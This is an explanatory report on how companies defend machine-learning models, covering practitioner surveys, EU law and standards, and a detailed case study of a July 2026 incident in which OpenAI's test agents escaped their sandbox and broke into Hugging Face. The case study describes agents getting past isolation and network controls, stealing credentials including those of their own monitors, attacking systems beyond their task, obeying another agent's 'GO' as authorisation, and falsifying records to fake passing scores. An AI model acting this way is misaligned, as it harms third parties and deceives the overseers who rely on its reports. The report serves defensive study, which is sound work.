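In many companies, no single team is responsible for defending models against attacks. Mink and colleagues found that separate teams collected data, built models and deployed them, often without knowing much about each other's work. Security staff were even less involved in this work, and one interviewee had never worked on a project with them. A defence against poisoning may need one team to clean the data and another to change the training, so neither can put it in place alone. At the shop, the engineer who trains the fraud classifier might not know that a contractor had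 labelled the orders.

Some practitioners also misunderstand the attacks. One interviewee believed that adversarial examples were possible only if an intruder got deep into the company's systems and changed its data. A thief who splits a purchase into small orders to avoid detection needs no such access. Interviewees mostly learned what their projects required, and the people who set those requirements were often not technical. Among the 12 professionals in the study by Kakkad and colleagues, those with a background in security tended to worry more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference, but the sample is too small for this to be more than a hint. The students had the same gap in their knowledge, although they had volunteered as security enthusiasts. Nine of the 15 had learned about web attacks from hacking competitions, but only one had learned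 about attacks on models.

Other companies leave the problem to their suppliers. Security analysts told Siva Kumar's team that they expected well-known toolkits to be secure already. Most of the people Digregorio and colleagues surveyed felt safer loading a model from a hub that scans its files.

Developers in the 2023 interviews were short of time and considered specialists in these attacks too expensive. Some organisations would give up a little accuracy for security, while others would give up none. One interviewee said that a bank's security staff had to adapt to the modellers, because lost accuracy meant lost money. This is a good reason to be wary of robust training, which often reduces accuracy, but it doesn't justify going without logs, an allow-list or a cap on refunds, since these don't change the model's parameters.

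Even a company that pays for red teaming may not want to hear the results. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, describes a team that paused the sensors feeding a weather prediction system. The team's managers, who wanted the defenders to win, were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another tester in the study worked from a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. Such a list could catch a chatbot using a forbidden word, but it would miss an email that falsely claims a manager has approved a refund, because the email contains none of the listed terms.

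### Whether low adoption is a reasonable judgement

Doing little about these attacks can be reasonable. Respondents to the 2022 survey who considered an attack irrelevant usually had a specific reason. For poisoning, the most common was that outsiders could not reach the training data. One respondent's organisation used data only from its own clinical studies. Others replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. In the larger survey that Grosse and colleagues published in 2023, many systems also gave outsiders little or no access. If a company expects a $50,000 loss from an attack once in a hundred years, the threat costs it an average of $500 a year, so a $5,000 annual testing programme would waste money.

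The weak point in this argument is the estimate of once in a hundred years. If a share a of organisations suffers an attack and each notices it with probability d, the share that reports one is

a × d.

The five reports from 139 people, or 3.6%, could mean that 3.6% of organisations were attacked and all noticed, or that 36% were attacked and one in ten noticed. The survey cannot distinguish between these cases, but the 2023 interviews suggest that few attacked organisations notice, because nearly all the interviewees worked without monitoring for attacks. The UK survey has the same limitation because, as the security company NCC Group points out, it captures only incidents that organisations identified and were willing to report.

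That does not prove that hidden attacks are common, but a company that keeps no logs cannot cite the absence of known attacks as evidence that it is safe. The case for doing little is strongest for a model that strangers can neither query nor influence through its training data. It is weak for the shop, whose assistant takes emails from anyone and can pay out money. Keeping records is a sensible first step for a company that is unsure, because it costs little and would help the company judge whether the other three practices are worth paying for.

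### What EU law requires in December 2026

The most detailed security duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications, decides who gets a loan or controls safety in transport. The Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category, so the shop's classifier is probably not high-risk. Its support assistant probably isn't either.

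For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to identify foreseeable risks and test the system. Article 15 requires robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 does not prescribe particular tests or forms of isolation. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which might be too short to trace a slow poisoning attack.

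None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027, and those covered by product safety law have until 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

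One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

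Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 regulation did not postpone this article, but the article seems to have little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that define a high-risk system start to apply. The article covers only grave harm, such as serious injury or a breach of fundamental rights, so a string of false refunds would not qualify.

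Developers of general-purpose models have had binding duties since August 2025, and the authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to carry out adversarial testing, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and its security measures include sandboxes around models. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament notes that following it does not give a company the same presumption of compliance.

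The 2026 regulation also gave the EU's AI Office new powers that would help an investigator. The office can order a company to provide access and to retain data and documents when a system is built on the company's own general-purpose model or is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A company that ignores such an order faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

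The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general, sets shorter reporting deadlines than the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report follows within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. A company that sells fraud detection software would have to comply, but the shop probably would not, since it only uses such software. If the assistant sent a customer's address to a stranger, though, EU data protection law could require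 the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

### Voluntary standards

The European standards organisation ETSI has a baseline standard for the cybersecurity of AI systems, EN 304 223, which covers all four practices more directly than the AI Act does. The table compares the two.

| Practice | AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) |
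|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Identify foreseeable risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Analyse threats and review them regularly |
| Adversarial testing | Test the system and address listed attacks | Carry out adversarial testing | Test security before release |
| Isolation | Not named, but can form part of cybersecurity | Not named, but can form part of cybersecurity | Separate environments for development and tuning |
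| Records and response | Keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Track and report serious incidents | Log actions and maintain an incident plan |

In the United States, NIST's guidance is also voluntary for private companies. Its taxonomy of attacks helps with threat modelling, and its 2024 guide to developing generative AI securely, SP 800-218A, adds advice on testing, separate development environments and responding to vulnerabilities. Neither the ETSI standard nor the NIST guide sets a maximum attack success rate, so a company that follows them still has to decide when a model is safe enough to release.

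## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of all four

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated research environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Both companies have since published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have read many of the agents' records, so it is possible to examine closely how the four practices performed against a capable attacker.

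OpenAI had to contain agents that it was running in a research environment with the safeguards of its public products switched off, while Hugging Face had to keep intruders out of a public service that processes datasets from strangers.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. During such tests, OpenAI turns off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure a model's full ability before choosing safeguards. Greenblatt reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

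| Date | OpenAI's research environment | Hugging Face's production systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared package service | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that service | |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym, but the test continues | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents control the package service and take it offline | |
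| 7 July | Tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents run code on 41 dataset workers and reach several clusters |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | Hugging Face confirms matching evidence |

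### The attacker OpenAI had planned for

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI lists three risks that its controls were meant to address: unauthorised outbound traffic, connections to forbidden addresses, and too little information about which model had done what on the network. The list is reasonable if each agent works alone, but it omits the risk that agents pass discoveries from one run to the next, so that a new agent can start where an earlier one stopped.

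OpenAI had some reason to expect a determined attacker, since the test required agents to find and exploit flaws. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A threat model that treated the agent as the attacker would have recorded that its goal was a passing score and that it had a shell, access to the package service and a great deal of time.

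The company now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. It expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately.

### A shared service between isolated containers

Each run had its own container without direct internet access. But agents often needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers contact an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and many containers used the same credential for it, so it connected containers that OpenAI wanted to keep apart.

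On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got out through the package service instead. A stronger container would not have closed this route, because the containers were allowed to contact the service.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this bad design and a classic failure to keep systems separate. Makers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually break through, so they build further defences behind the first. In Horatau's view, OpenAI did not make that assumption when it ran a model trained to exploit software.

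OpenAI describes the arrangement as a balance between security and usefulness, based on what it knew about the threat at the time. Some tasks needed packages or web pages, and an internal copy was safer than letting every container contact public sites. OpenAI adds in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service.

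Horatau has the better argument about the design. Unknown flaws explain how the agents got through the service, but not why OpenAI relied on one service to keep them off the internet. OpenAI also could not solve the problem by fixing flaws one at a time. It blocked one in early July, and the agents found another way out within two days. Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's corrected release lists eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

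The agents' behaviour was less ordinary. They used the shared service to divide up work, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. A single intruder with the same access would have had to give up such experiments or start again after each failure.

### Alerts before and after the intrusion

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

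The agents' heavy use of the service crashed it late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Before restarting the tests on 7 July, they rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. As a side effect, this erased the message board. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new board that afternoon.

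According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The responders of 27 June had already identified the board. If the people deciding whether to restart had known this, they would have had a reason to ask why the agents kept attacking the service, as well as how to repair it.

The next alert came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual use of the package service's credentials. Responders began stopping the test at 17.37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, and took over a machine that ran the package service. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which shows why a company should prevent an agent from accessing the systems that monitor it.

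Nothing in this alert pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face also recognised the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents had stored the files.

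OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data. If the two companies had compared suspicious accounts and server names then, they might have found the connection three days sooner. By 20 July, nine days had passed since the first code ran on Hugging Face's workers.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face's pipeline

Hugging Face accepts files from anyone, so its main trust boundary lies where its software starts to process an uploaded dataset. The agents got in at that point. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that made a worker, one of the processes that prepare data for display, run the attacker's code.

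The damage spread because the worker could reach other systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one worker to administrator or host-level access on several clusters of machines. They obtained credentials for cloud services, code repositories, the company's private network and its staff messaging system, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected temporary credentials from a service that gives out a machine's identity. After its 2024 tests on another part of Hugging Face, Wiz had advised blocking containers from accessing that kind of service.

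Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that its container images and published packages were clean. Those checks mattered to the many companies that load models from the site, including companies like the shop.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that separates real signals from routine noise in security alerts. No single alert was decisive, but the company noticed the attack when several signals fitted together. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, found that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously exploring what it could do. An intruder like this sets off fewer obvious alarms than one that deletes files, so combining weak signals is especially useful.

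Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after they first ran code on a worker. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests weekend cover had been weak.

### Language models as log analysts

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The count starts two days before the agents ran code in production because it includes their activity on a third-party system they used as a base.

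Hugging Face had its own language-model agents read the log. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models that other companies host. The investigation required sending these models many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

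Hugging Face's advice is to choose and test such a model before an attack. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after the disclosure, is a guide to doing so. Greenblatt's experience supports the advice. He and two METR researchers also ran into filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the agents' records, and they could continue only because OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. Most victims could not count on getting such a version during an attack.

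A language model can read far more than a person, but its conclusions still need checking. The three investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days, and their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large part of the data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators could not check everything by hand, and they could not rule out deliberate deception because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation.

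They did test parts of the analysis. They checked whether their records were complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that well over 95% of the relevant messages came from agents in their collection. The records gave no times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could supply. The shop could do the same on a small scale by having a person trace a random sample of the emails a model has classified.

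### What METR and Redwood Research found

Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and investigated under contract with METR. The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

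The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The effect resembles a prompt injection from one agent to another. A few agents refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

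Greenblatt and his colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fake a pass on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. By either account, the attack was pointless, because agents had already worked out the answers the scorer required. They expected it to check how they had found those answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

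This expectation also led agents to falsify records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), an agent had replaced the result of one command with the result of another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they cannot exclude better-hidden ones. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. The two accounts seem to conflict unless they refer to different copies of the records.

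Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers reset during the run. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines that held it, so an agent could have deleted messages before then. The investigators think this is unlikely, but a write-only log on a separate machine would have shown whether any were deleted.

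The investigators had no access to the main model. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted such investigators to have access like that of US transport accident investigators.

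The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it. The public account of why the test continued after 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI, which made that decision. METR's proposal for independent investigations is meant to close this kind of gap.

### Repairs to the research environment

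OpenAI began changing the environment on 20 July. The table shows how far the main repairs had got by late August.

| Repair | Status in late August 2026 | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVMs for high-risk or untrusted code | Required | An agent that escapes a container can attack the machine below it |
| Outbound access | Denied to all workloads at first, then limited to approved destinations | Agents reached the internet through permitted services |
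| Separate network limits around the sandbox and the cluster | Part of the new design for high-risk work | One failure could open a route outside |
| Shared package service | Removed from the container environment | It connected the agents to each other and to the internet |
| Automated attacks on the infrastructure | First assessments under way, continuous testing in development | New flaws and mistakes in settings |
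| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Required in tool-using training and tests for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level | The existing monitors did not cover ExploitGym |
| Faster shutdown | A 30-minute rule for severe alerts, with automatic tools in development | Responders took hours to begin stopping the test |

Removing the package service and adding independent network limits address the route the agents took. MicroVMs are more relevant to the 19 July attack, in which agents exploited the kernel of a machine that ran the service. OpenAI also extended its repairs to services outside the sandbox, because connecting a sealed microVM to a weak service would repeat the original mistake.

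These changes have delayed much of OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while some other work was resuming slowly. Before the incident, the company had accepted more risk so that agents could install packages easily, and the resulting lack of separation led to these delays.

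Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters.

### Using agents to attack the infrastructure

After the incident, OpenAI used its own models to look for flaws in important parts of its research infrastructure. It wants agents to do this continuously, because a change that seems unrelated to security can reopen a route that engineers had closed. The agents would try to break specific guarantees, such as the rule that high-risk code cannot reach the internet.

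Such a test is easier to judge than a chatbot's answer. The shop could put an attacking agent in a copy of the support assistant's container and tell it to contact a server that the shop controls. If a request arrives there, the isolation has failed. The shop could repeat the test, using invented customers and test credentials, whenever it adds a service or changes its allow-list.

The tester itself needs containment, as ExploitGym showed, and someone has to remove what it leaves behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a stored key and attack code that earlier agents had left in the package service. The later agents used these to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack. A red-team agent that leaves its tools behind could save a real intruder the same work.

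A failed attack during testing is also limited evidence that a sandbox is secure. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents that later escaped had far more time than a single tester would have, and they helped one another. A realistic test would let several agents share what they learn.

### How much warning better monitoring would have given

No outside organisation appears to have published a test of the repaired environment, so the evidence that the repairs work comes from OpenAI. In its preliminary experiments, agents on ExploitGym tasks were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results support using production safeguards in internal tests where possible.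 But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent started the main message board. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, the reduction would still leave ten attacking.

OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This claim is counterfactual and does not measure how the monitoring performs in use. OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, an advantage they would not have against an unfamiliar attack. OpenAI did not say how often the monitors raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a test with 30,000 agents would produce 30 false alarms.

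An earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. Under the new rule, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have made pausing the test the default in June, provided that the monitoring system had classed a test agent's network scan as severe enough.
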